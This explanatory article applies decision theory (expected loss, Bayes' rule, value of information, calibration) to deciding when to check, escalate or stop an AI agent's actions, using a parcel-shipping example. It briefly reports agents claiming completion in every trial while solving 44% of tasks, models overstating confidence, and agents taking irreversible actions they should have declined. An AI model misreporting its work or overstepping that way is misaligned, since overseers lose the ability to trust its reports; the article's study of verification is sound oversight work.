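# Allocating verification effort by expected risk reduction: when to keep checking, escalate, restrict or stop an AI system's action

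## The decision to be made and its terms

Verification is any step that uses resources and gives evidence on whether an AI system's answer or action is right. Examples include running a test suite, asking a second model, looking up a fact, reasoning for longer and asking the user a question. Each uses money, computing time or somebody's attention, so whoever runs the system has to decide how much checking a case deserves and what to do with the case once the checking ends. Most of the theory dates from between 1945 and 1991. It has only recently been applied to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail, databases and payment services.

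*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send a parcel to an address stored in its memory. The user supplied the address sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the parcel contains routine printed documents, looking the address up again is more trouble than a wrong delivery would be, so the agent should ship. If the parcel contains a valuable item, the agent should confirm the address first, and should not ship if it can't get confirmation. Because the memory is identical in both cases, any score computed from the entry's age, source and confidence will be the same for both parcels and can't be used to decide which one to check.

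A check's accuracy is also a poor guide to where to use it. A lookup that catches nine in ten stale addresses removes as many errors from a thousand document parcels as from a thousand valuable ones. Ranking checks by the number of errors they remove would rate the two uses equally, even though checking the valuable parcels prevents much larger losses.

Wang and colleagues built a gate, software that sits between an agent's plan and its execution, to act on this difference, and tested it in simulation. In one experiment they held the action and the evidence fixed and varied only the size of the loss from a mistake, with 500 cases at each of three levels. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At the high level it never allowed a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed one in 64.2% of cases. The experimenters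 set the losses themselves, so the experiment tests the rule but not anyone's ability to estimate losses in a live system.

### The available decisions

An operator, or a gate acting on the operator's behalf, has six options.

| Decision | In the shipping case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Send the parcel to the remembered address | Nothing if the address is right, the full loss if it is wrong |
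| Check | Ask the user, or look the address up in the order system | The price of the check, with the decision still to make |
| Escalate | Pass the order to a person or a stronger model | Their time and the delay, plus the loss in cases they also get wrong |
| Restrict | Ship by a service that holds the parcel until the recipient confirms | Some speed or usefulness, plus whatever harm remains possible |
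| Decline | Do not ship | The value of a delivery that may have been perfectly fine |
| Interrupt | Recall a parcel already on its way | The recall, the wasted work and any harm already done |

After a check, the agent faces the same choices again, with better evidence and a little less money. The other five options are terminal decisions about what to do with the case once checking ends. Wang and colleagues give their gate only two of these, proceeding and abstaining (called declining here). Most deployments have more, and the extra options change how much checking is worthwhile. For example, if the agent can send the parcel by a service that allows a recall, a wrong address costs less, so a lookup that was worth its price before may no longer be.

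A system that declines every action does no harm and needs no checks, but its users get nothing done. Safety figures alone don't show this, so Wang and colleagues report each one alongside coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts on its own. On ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone-style tools, a policy of always proceeding had full coverage and did harm in two thirds of cases. Their gate executed no harmful action among the cases it could judge, but it acted in only 44.17% of them. Harm still occurred in 7.03% of all episodes, because that count includes mistakes in the agent's plan or in its reading of what the user wanted.

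### Expected loss and the five symbols

Five quantities are enough to state the basic problem:

- *p*, the chance that acting is wrong;
- *L*, the loss if it is;
- *d*, the cost of declining;
- *c*, the cost of one check;
- *r*, the probability that a check reports correctly.

The three costs, *L*, *d* and *c*, must be in the same unit. This can be dollars or any other common scale, because multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison between them.

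From here on, "risk" means expected loss, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. With a single kind of harm, it is the probability *p* times the loss *L*, so a 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. If the same wrong address also brought a 1% chance of a privacy breach costing 500, the total would be 10 + 5 = 15. Expected loss is an average over many similar cases, and no single parcel loses exactly that amount.

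The expected loss becomes useful when it is compared with the loss from the alternatives. Suppose not shipping the valuable item means a loss of 8. Shipping it unchecked has an expected loss of 10, so an agent with only those two options should not ship. If the parcel holds documents and a wrong address means a loss of only 2, the expected loss of shipping unchecked is 0.2. Even a perfect check could save no more than that, so a check that costs 1 is not worth making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces this kind of reasoning, using expected utility instead of expected loss, with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The sensible choice depends on how likely rain is and on how much the walker minds carrying the umbrella or getting wet.

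### What a check's report means

A check can err by passing a wrong action (a miss) or by flagging a correct one (a false alarm). If 100 of 1,000 shipments would go to a stale address, a check with *r* = 0.9 flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 90 of the 900 shipments with good addresses.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here it amounts to counting the bad addresses among all the shipments that got the same report. Of the 180 shipments with a warning, 90 are bad, so a warning raises the chance of error from 10% to 50%. Of the 820 with a clean report, 10 are bad, so a clean report lowers it to about 1.2%. In symbols:

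- after a clean report, the chance of error is *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*];
- after a warning, it is *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

A warning from a check that is right 90% of the time means a 90% chance of error only if half the cases were bad to begin with. When errors are rare, false alarms from the many good cases can match or outnumber the true ones.

Using a single *r* is a simplification because it assumes that the check is equally reliable on right and wrong actions. Many checks are not. For example, a thin test suite may pass nearly all good code and a good deal of bad code. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, since a miss lets the full loss *L* through, while a false alarm causes, at worst, an unnecessary refusal. Frequent false alarms, though, will use up the time and patience of whoever has to deal with them.

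Higher stakes can remove the reason to check. Suppose a wrong shipment would mean a loss of 1,000 and the agent has one check available. A clean report still leaves a 1.2% chance of error, so the expected loss from shipping is about 12, compared with 8 from declining. The agent should decline whichever report comes back, so it has no reason to run the check. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for a single imperfect check. As the loss from a mistake grows, with everything else held fixed, the best decision on the same memory moves from proceeding to checking and then to declining without a check (if the check is too expensive, the middle stage disappears). The limit of one check matters because two clean reports from independent checks would reduce the chance of error to about 0.14% and the expected loss to about 1.4, making it reasonable to ship again.

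The reasoning so far takes *p* as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. Estimates are calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. If 30% of them turn out wrong, the true expected loss at *L* = 100 is 30, and the agent has been accepting three times the risk it estimated. The recorded confidence of 0.72 in the shipping address doesn't guarantee that the chance of error is 28%. When Wang and colleagues used raw confidence values as probabilities, the average gap between stated and observed rates was about 32 percentage points. Fitting the estimates to past outcomes reduced the gap to about 8 points, which is still large compared with a *p* of 0.1.

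### Origins

Four lines of work, each starting from a different question, supplied the theory.

The first was about when to stop collecting evidence. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained that comparing two shell designs over a fixed number of firings wasted rounds when the better design was obvious early. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) replaced the fixed sample with a rule for deciding, after every observation, whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or observe again. In a companion paper of the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, he let the investigator decide what risks of a wrong decision were acceptable.

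Ronald Howard asked what a piece of information is worth to someone who does not have it yet. Wang and colleagues credit his *Information Value Theory* (1966) for the principle that information has value only through its ability to change a decision.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. Refusing more often reduces errors, and Chow derived the best rule for trading errors against rejections.

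In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald asked when another step of a machine's own reasoning is worth the time it takes. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and who has time to run only some of the simulations that would inform her. The value of running a simulation is how much it is expected to improve her final decision, minus a penalty for the time it takes. She should stop and act once no simulation has a positive value.

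### Why the question is pressing now

A wrong answer on a screen does no damage until somebody relies on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect at once, for example when it sends a message or ships a parcel. Wang and colleagues point out that many such actions are irreversible. They cite work from 2026 in which agents recognised that they should have declined an irreversible action only after carrying it out. They also cite a benchmark of memories that later events had invalidated. The best model reached 55.2% accuracy even when the updated evidence had been retrieved for it, so an agent can have the correction available and still act on the old fact.

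An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has solved it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how organisations evaluate and run agents that write software, describes a model that submitted work in every trial, although an external test found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

The capacity to check has limits that cheaper computation does not remove. Jarmak starts with a large organisation whose code spans many repositories and whose tests are too slow or too incomplete to check every change fully. Reviewers' time was already scarce there before agents began to produce changes. At that scale, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, and the reviewer sees only the evidence that somebody arranged to record. Jarmak presents this as an assumption about large codebases and warns against applying it to a small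 one without testing it. Where it holds, time spent reviewing harmless changes leaves less time for reviewing dangerous ones.

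## Working out what a check is worth

The valuable parcel from earlier has a 10% chance of a stale address (*p* = 0.1). The loss is 100 if it goes astray (*L*) and 8 if it isn't shipped (*d*). A lookup costs 1 (*c*) and is right 90% of the time (*r* = 0.9).

Without the lookup, the agent would decline, since shipping has an expected loss of 10. With it, the agent can wait for the report before choosing. A clean report, which comes back with probability 0.82, brings the expected loss of shipping down to about 1.22, so the agent ships. A warning, with probability 0.18, raises it to 50, so the agent declines and loses 8. The average over the two reports, plus the price of the lookup, is

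0.82 × 1.22 + 0.18 × 8 + 1 = 1 + 1.44 + 1 = 3.44.

The agent was going to lose 8 and now expects to lose 3.44, so the lookup is worth 4.56 after paying for it.

The same calculation is easier to follow with a thousand such parcels. Declining all of them loses 8,000. Looking up every address costs 1,000. The agent then ships 820 parcels, of which 10 go astray and lose another 1,000, and holds back 180 at a cost of 1,440. The total, including the lookups, is 3,440. Half of the 180 parcels held back had good addresses, so false alarms account for 720 of the total.

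| Policy | Expected loss per parcel |
|---|---|
| Ship without checking | 10 |
| Decline without checking | 8 |
| Check, then ship whatever the report | 11 |
| Check, then decline whatever the report | 9 |
| Check, then ship only after a clean report | 3.44 |
| Know for certain, at no cost, whether the address is right | 0.8 |

A check is worth running only if the agent would act differently depending on which of the two results it gets. If the agent would ship either way, it uses resources on the check and gains nothing.

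### Perfect information, sample information and net value

Statisticians and health economists have standard names for these quantities. In *Value of Information*, Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019) define each one as a difference in expected loss and credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with the first detailed account.

The *expected value of perfect information* is the expected loss of the best decision now, minus the expected loss if the decision-maker could learn the truth first. An agent that knew which addresses were good would ship those 90% of parcels at no loss and decline the other 10% at a loss of 8 each. Its expected loss would be 0.8, so perfect information is worth 8 − 0.8 = 7.2.

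The *expected value of sample information* is the same difference for imperfect evidence of a given quality. For the lookup, it is 8 − 2.44 = 5.56, about 77% of the value of perfect information. This is the gross value of information (VOI). Subtracting the cost of the evidence, which is 1 for the lookup, gives a net value of 4.56. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this net value the expected net benefit of sampling.

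To write these for any single check, let π be the probability of a clean report, (1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *r*), and let *p*(clean) and *p*(warning) be the chances of error after each report. Then:

- perfect-information value = min(*pL*, *d*) − *p* × min(*L*, *d*);
- gross VOI = min(*pL*, *d*) − [π × min(*p*(clean) × *L*, *d*) + (1 − π) × min(*p*(warning) × *L*, *d*)];
- net VOI = gross VOI − *c*.

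Each "min" stands for a choice between shipping and declining. The first is made without evidence, and those inside the square brackets are made after a report.

The value of perfect information is useful to calculate because no real check can be worth more, and the calculation doesn't need *r*. Looking up this address isn't worth 9, however good the lookup. For the parcel of documents, where a wrong delivery loses only 2, perfect information is worth nothing if not shipping still loses 8, because even an agent that knew the address was stale would lose less by sending the documents anyway.

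Jackson and colleagues also define the value of learning one uncertain quantity while the others stay uncertain, which they use to find the weak points in estimates of HIV prevalence. Suppose the 10% chance of a wrong delivery is made up of a 6% chance of a stale address and a 4% chance that the parcel holds the wrong item, and that the two never occur together. Learning only whether the address is stale is worth 3.52, and learning only whether the item is wrong is worth 1.68. Learning both is worth 7.2, more than their sum. This is because the agent starts out preferring to decline by a margin of 2, and either fact on its own has to overcome that margin to change the decision. Valuing facts one at a time can therefore undervalue a pair of checks.

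*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this kind of valuation to the questions an agent asks a person. The benchmark poses each decision as an optimisation problem with some facts missing, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. It also includes control facts that leave the plan unchanged, so asking about them has no value for the decision, even if the question sounds sensible.

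### Why "expected risk reduction" is misleading

A natural measure of a check's benefit is how much it reduces risk, but the obvious ways to calculate this give wrong answers.

One mistake is to credit the check with a reduction of 8.8 because a clean report lowers the expected loss of shipping from 10 to about 1.2. This ignores the warnings, which raise the expected loss of shipping from 10 to 50. Another mistake is to assume that because the lookup catches 90% of errors, it saves 90% of 10, or 9. That figure assumes that the agent can stop a flagged parcel without loss, but holding parcels back adds 1.44 to the expected loss. It also measures the saving from an expected loss of 10, although the agent could already reduce that to 8 by declining to ship. Subtracting 1.44 and 2 from 9 gives the correct gross value of 5.56.

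Averaging over both reports and keeping the action fixed avoids those mistakes and produces a different one. If the agent ships whatever happens, its expected loss after the check is 0.82 × 1.22 + 0.18 × 50 = 1 + 9 = 10, exactly what it was before. Wang and colleagues show that this is no accident of the numbers. Let *b*(*z*) be the probability that the world is in state *z* (here, that the address is good or stale), let *L*(*a*, *z*) be the loss from action *a* in that state, and let Pr(*o* | *z*) be the probability of report *o* in that state. The argument takes three steps:

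1. The expected loss of *a* after the check is the sum, over all reports and states, of Pr(*o*) × *b*(*z* | *o*) × *L*(*a*, *z*).
2. By Bayes' rule, Pr(*o*) × *b*(*z* | *o*) = *b*(*z*) × Pr(*o* | *z*), so the sum becomes the total over states of *b*(*z*) × *L*(*a*, *z*), each multiplied by the sum of Pr(*o* | *z*) over reports.
3. In any given state the probabilities of the possible reports add up to 1. What remains is the sum of *b*(*z*) × *L*(*a*, *z*), which is the expected loss of *a* before the check.

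A program might score each check by the fall in the planned action's expected loss, minus the resources the check uses, *c*. Every check would therefore score −*c*, and if the program ran only checks with positive scores, it would never check anything.

The program gets the right score when it compares the best decision before the check with the best decision after each report. It also follows that free information never has a negative value on average. After any report, the best available decision is at least as good as the agent's original one. By the result just proved, keeping the original decision has the same expected loss before and after the check, so choosing again can only match or reduce that loss. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof of the same property for an agent choosing actions over time and describes it as a simple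 case of a theorem by David Blackwell.

A check has zero gross value when the same choice is best whatever the evidence shows. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves this for laboratories deciding whether to pay for another measurement. It adds that a measurement's net value can be negative, and that a laboratory can avoid this loss only by keeping the option not to measure. A policy of always checking removes that option.

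The same reasoning applies to an agent's own further thinking, such as the emergency manager's tornado simulations. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, warns that finding the best sequence of computations can be harder than solving the problem they were meant to solve. But the value of a single check with two possible reports takes only a few multiplications to calculate.

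The proof assumes that the check gives information without changing anything in the world. Many useful checks also repair the errors they find. Suppose the lookup supplies the right address whenever it detects a stale one, and a false alarm leaves the good address in place. The agent can then ship every parcel. The expected loss is 1 from undetected errors plus 1 for the lookup, a total of 2, compared with 3.44 when a warning can only stop the parcel. Shipping itself becomes less risky because the lookup corrects the address on the label.

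*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) bases its whole model on checks of this type. Agents pass work along a chain, and a check catches some share of the errors inherited from the previous step. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no greater than the loss from a bad result multiplied by the chance that the input is bad, the increase in the share of inherited errors caught, and the chance that the current step makes no new error. With a loss of 100, a 10% chance of a bad input, a catch rate of 90% and no new errors, a check would be worth up to 9 compared with no check. If the current step made a new error a fifth of the time, the figure would fall to 7.2, because catching the old error does not help when there is a new one. Anand and Singh tested the model almost entirely on synthetic data, so it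 shows how the calculation changes when checks repair errors, but not how often real checks do so.

### How the value changes with the stakes

If the chance of error, the lookup and the loss from declining stay fixed, the best initial decision moves from shipping to checking to declining without a check as the loss from a wrong delivery rises. These are the three regimes that Wang and colleagues identified, and simple arithmetic gives the thresholds between them.

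Shipping beats declining when *L* is below 8 divided by the chance of error. That chance is 1.2% after a clean report and 50% after a warning, so the thresholds are 8 / 0.0122 = 656 and 8 / 0.5 = 16. The lookup has no gross value if *L* is under 16, because the agent ships after either report, or if *L* is over 656, because the agent declines after either report.

Between 16 and 656 the agent follows the report. Its expected loss, including the price of the lookup, is

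*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − π)*d* = 1 + 0.01*L* + 1.44 = 2.44 + 0.01*L*.

Shipping unchecked has an expected loss of 0.1*L*. The lookup is better once 0.09*L* exceeds 2.44, which happens at *L* = 27.1. Declining unchecked always costs 8, and the lookup is better until 0.01*L* exceeds 5.56, at *L* = 556. In general, the agent should check when *L* lies between

[*c* + (1 − π)*d*] / (*pr*) and [π*d* − *c*] / [*p*(1 − *r*)],

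provided that the first of these is smaller than the second.

| Loss if wrong (*L*) | Ship unchecked | Decline unchecked | Check, then choose | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 2 | Ship |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 2.64 | Ship |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 3.24 | Check |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 3.44 | Check |
| 400 | 40 | 8 | 6.44 | Check |
| 600 | 60 | 8 | 8.44 | Decline |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 9 | Decline |

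At *L* = 20 and *L* = 600, the lookup could still change the decision, so it would be worth making if it were free, but it saves less than its price of 1.

The value of checking rises until *L* = 80 and then falls, because that is where the agent's default action changes. Below 80, the agent would ship if it had no evidence, so the lookup helps by catching bad parcels, and each one caught saves more as the loss grows. Above 80, the agent would decline if it had no evidence, so the lookup helps by releasing good parcels. The most it can then save is the cost of declining the 82% of parcels that get a clean report, which is 6.56. The bad parcels it misses cost 0.01*L*, which grows with the loss until it cancels the saving.

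The gross value is greatest, at 5.76, where shipping and declining are equally attractive. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* finds that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between their existing options, and less the more strongly they prefer one.

A parcel with *L* = 50 shows how this differs from the common rule of checking until an action is safe enough. Shipping it unchecked has an expected loss of 5, which is better than declining, so an agent following that rule would ship it without the lookup. Doing the lookup first would reduce the expected loss to 2.94. In Wang and colleagues' gate, limits on expected loss and on the probability of serious harm determine whether an action is allowed, and VOI determines whether more evidence is worth gathering. Their three-regimes result does not include these limits.

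Agents should not, in general, stop checking dangerous actions as the stakes rise. The result here depends on the loss from declining staying at 8 while the loss from a wrong delivery grows, and often both grow. If the parcel holds a part that a factory needs to keep running, a refusal to ship also does serious harm. With *L* = 1,000 and *d* = 80, the lookup has a net value of 54.6, whereas with *d* = 8 it was not worth making. A check has some gross value exactly when the ratio *d*/*L* lies between the chance of error after a clean report and the chance of error after a warning, which here are 1.2% and 50%. The thresholds also hold only for an agent that has one check and can only ship or decline.

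### Reliability and price

The upper threshold exists only because the lookup sometimes passes a stale address. If *r* = 1, a clean report rules out error and the agent can ship at any stakes. Checking is then worthwhile for every parcel from *L* = 18 upwards, with a net value of 6.2 above *L* = 80. According to Wang and colleagues, this requires the check to cost less than (1 − *p*)*d*, the expected cost of refusing shipments that would have been fine, which is 7.2 here.

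| Reliability (*r*) | Check when *L* is between | Net value at *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73 and 91 | −0.36 |
| 0.7 | 53 and 143 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 27 and 556 | 4.56 |
| 0.99 | 19 and 6,136 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 18 and any higher value | 6.2 |

Treating a good check as perfect matters more as the stakes rise. It makes little difference at *L* = 100 whether a lookup is right 99% of the time or always, but at *L* = 10,000 it determines whether the agent should ship after a clean report. An agent that wrongly believed its 99% lookup to be perfect would ship after every clean report, with an expected loss of about 11.2 on each parcel shipped, compared with a loss of 8 for declining.

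A weak check can be worth nothing. With *L* = 100, the agent ships only if the chance of error is below 8%. A lookup has to be right about 56.1% of the time before its clean report can bring that chance down from 10% to 8%. Improving the lookup from 50% to 56% therefore adds six correct reports in every hundred but doesn't change the expected loss. Above 56.1%, each further percentage point of reliability is worth 0.164, so the lookup repays its price of 1 from about 62%. The first improvements in a check can thus be the least valuable, contrary to the usual expectation of diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the general observation to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984 and shows that it depends on how the amount of information is measured. The value of information shows diminishing returns throughout on one natural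 measure, but almost never does on another.

Raising the price of the lookup narrows the range of stakes in which it pays, from both ends. At a price of 5.76 the two thresholds meet at *L* = 80, and from then on there is no level of stakes at which the agent should check. The general condition for the range to be empty is

*c* ≥ *d*(1 − *p*)(2*r* − 1).

The factor 2*r* − 1 is 0 for a check no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect check. The cost of declining matters as much as reliability. If not shipping cost only 1, the right-hand side would be 0.72, and a lookup that costs 1 would never be worth making. The agent would ship the low-stakes parcels and decline the rest. If an operator lowers the cost of declining, for example by letting the agent easily try again later, fewer checks are worth making.

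### Uncertainty and the value of checking

Doctors have used the same three regimes for decades, with the stakes fixed and the probability of disease varying. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates the model to a 1980 paper by Pauker and colleagues. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the disease is unlikely enough, tests if its probability is in the middle range, and treats without testing if it is likely enough. Treating without a test corresponds to declining without a check, since both accept a known loss to guard against a worse one.

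For the parcel with *L* = 100, the lookup can change the decision if the chance of a stale address is between about 1% and 44%, but its expected benefit exceeds its price only between 2.2% and 37.8%. An address with a 5% chance of being stale is therefore worth checking. One with a 50% chance is not, even though the agent is most uncertain there, because a clean report would still leave a 10% chance of error, which is too high to ship.

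de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the medical formulas and make the same distinction between changing a decision and repaying a cost. A test that is expensive or harmful can be the wrong choice even inside the testing range, typically for patients who are only just above the lower threshold. They also report thresholds from a study that put hypothetical HIV patients with possible tuberculosis to clinicians and assumed a rapid molecular test. For a stable outpatient with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, testing was worthwhile between a 6.2% and a 96% chance of disease. For an unstable outpatient, for whom a missed diagnosis is more dangerous, the range was 0.92% to 77%. Higher stakes brought both thresholds down, as they do for the parcel.

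The range of error probabilities that justifies a check changes with the stakes, so an agent can't rely on a fixed level of confidence to decide when to check. With *L* = 20 instead of 100, the lookup is worthwhile when the chance of error is between about 15.5% and 74%. The address with a 5% chance of error then needs no check and the one with a 50% chance does, whereas at *L* = 100 the reverse is true. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of agents that ask the user a question whenever their confidence falls below a cut-off, which must be retuned for each task. Their agent instead weighs the expected gain from asking against the effort the question demands of the user, and they apply this method without retuning to settings from casual games to medical diagnosis.

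Uncertainty is an equally poor guide for agents that learn by trial and error. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers when it is worthwhile for such an agent to consult a language model. If every plausible model of a situation recommends the same action, advice cannot improve the choice, even when the rewards are very noisy. Unfamiliarity is similarly misleading, because a new situation may have one obviously best action, while the choice between actions may still be close in a familiar one.

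The same rule applies when the operator is unsure how well a check works. In Anand and Singh's model, a cheap automated test sometimes degrades without the operator knowing, though the operator can watch for signs of trouble. Knowing the test's state is valuable only if the operator would choose a different check when the test is degraded. In their simulations, when one check was best in both states, adapting to the signs gained nothing over the best fixed mix of checks.

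Doing these sums can give very different answers from judgement. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, the calculated threshold for treatment was around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Some of the gap may come from factors that the calculation omits. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including the cost of treatment and the regret of treating wrongly raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still well below their intuitive threshold of 52.5%.

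## Estimating the chance of error, the cost of error and the reliability of a check

The calculations so far took *p*, *L* and *r* as known, but whoever runs a live system has to estimate them. Each estimate only has to be accurate enough to put the case on the right side of a threshold. The lookup for the valuable parcel is worth doing when the chance of error is between 2.2% and 37.8%, so an agent that estimates 10% when the true chance is 30% still makes the right choice. An agent that estimates 1% when the true chance is 10% ships the parcel without checking, and its expected loss is 10 per parcel instead of 3.44. Language models tend to err in this more damaging direction, by underestimating their own chance of error.

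### From stated confidence to a probability

The simplest way to estimate the chance of error is to ask the model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked another agent built on the same model how likely each patch was to be correct. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, while its true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

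The percentage a model gives as its confidence is generated text and may not reflect what the model has learned about its own accuracy. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but stated confidence lies along a separate direction, almost at right angles to that signal.

A model's stated probability of success can be far too high and still help predict which problems it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only 10.3%. Still, in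 a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time (a statistic called AUROC), compared with 50% for an uninformative score. An operator should therefore use past cases to work out what a stated confidence means, as with the lookup's report.

Calibration methods supply that meaning by fitting a curve from scores to outcomes, using cases with known answers. Platt scaling, or logistic calibration, fits the curve

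estimated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*)),

where *s* is the score, and *a* and *b* are the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. With only two numbers to fit, it needs few cases, but it assumes that the true relation has this S shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and, wherever a higher group has succeeded less often than the one below, merges the two and gives both their joint rate. It can follow any rising curve but needs more data, because chance can produce a step in a small group. Applied to Khaitan and colleagues' results, it gives the last column here:

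| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 33.3% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 33.3% |

The model failed on the only problem in the top band, so the method merges that band with the one below, which gives three successes in nine.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far estimated probabilities are from observed rates. It groups cases with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The ECE was 0.513 for the mathematical problems. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 for an agent that answers factual questions and can accept a penalty to search documents first.

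The result depends on where the groups begin and end, so ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer the *Brier score* in *ConfidenceBench*. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The stated probabilities for the mathematical problems scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Stating the true average of 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093. The isotonic estimates score 0.084, but this overstates their accuracy because they were fitted and scored on the same cases.

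A perfectly calibrated estimate can still fail to help the agent decide which parcels to check. If the agent gives every parcel a 10% chance of error and 10% are wrong, the ECE is 0. If a better score splits the parcels into two halves with error rates of 1% and 19%, the ECE is still 0 and the Brier score improves only from 0.09 to 0.082. But the expected loss falls from 3.44 to 2.96, because the agent can ship the lower-risk half without a lookup.

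Recalibration can't produce such a split, because it never moves a lower-scored case above a higher-scored one. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates could be little more informative than knowing that about a third of the patches worked. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, at about twice the price. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad patches almost equally, so it added nothing that recalibration couldn't. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

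Where a model's own report provides this little information, the task may provide more. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, predict a coding agent's chance of success from features such as the problem statement, the state of the code and the tests.

### When a score works better on some cases than on others

A single calibration curve can be wrong for every group of questions it covers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without inside knowledge, so a correction fitted to both kinds of question together would suit neither.

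*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) examines how this affects a checking budget ("heteroskedastic" describes noise whose size varies from case to case). Three models, Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, wrote solutions to 500 short programming problems, checkable by unit tests. The first two also answered 5,000 mathematics problems. Each policy's budget was a fixed share of the cost of checking every output, and Yang compared policies by hit rate, the share of checked outputs that were wrong. The basic policy combined three measures of the model's uncertainty about its own words into one score, divided that score by the expected cost of the check, and checked every output whose result was above a single threshold.

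Yang then sorted the outputs into four groups by expected price. These are the results for Qwen3-8B's programs with a budget of 20%:

| Price of the check | Programs that were wrong | Checked under one threshold | Checked under a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 42.3% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Second | 50.0% | 21.6% | 20.9% |
| Third | 58.1% | 18.6% | 21.7% |
| Highest quarter | 71.4% | 15.1% | 19.1% |

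The single threshold led to the most checking where errors were rarest and the least where they were most common. Dividing the score by price moves expensive cases down the ranking, and the score was too weak to offset this for the ones with errors. In the most expensive group, its correlation with error was 0.157 for Qwen3-8B, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.059 for GPT-4o-mini. Yang calls such signals near-random, which may be too strong for Qwen3-8B, because the group has only about 125 programs and 94.7% of the few that the single threshold selected there were wrong.

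Separate thresholds raised the hit rate on the programs from 61.0% to 66.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 68.6% to 83.7% for LLaMA3-8B and from 54.5% to 61.0% for GPT-4o-mini. A more sophisticated rule that learned from feedback but shared one score across all groups gained less than a percentage point for each model. A higher hit rate doesn't always mean that more errors are found. For Qwen3-8B, the group figures imply that just under 130 errors are found per thousand programs with or without separate thresholds, but separate thresholds require about 202 checks instead of 215.

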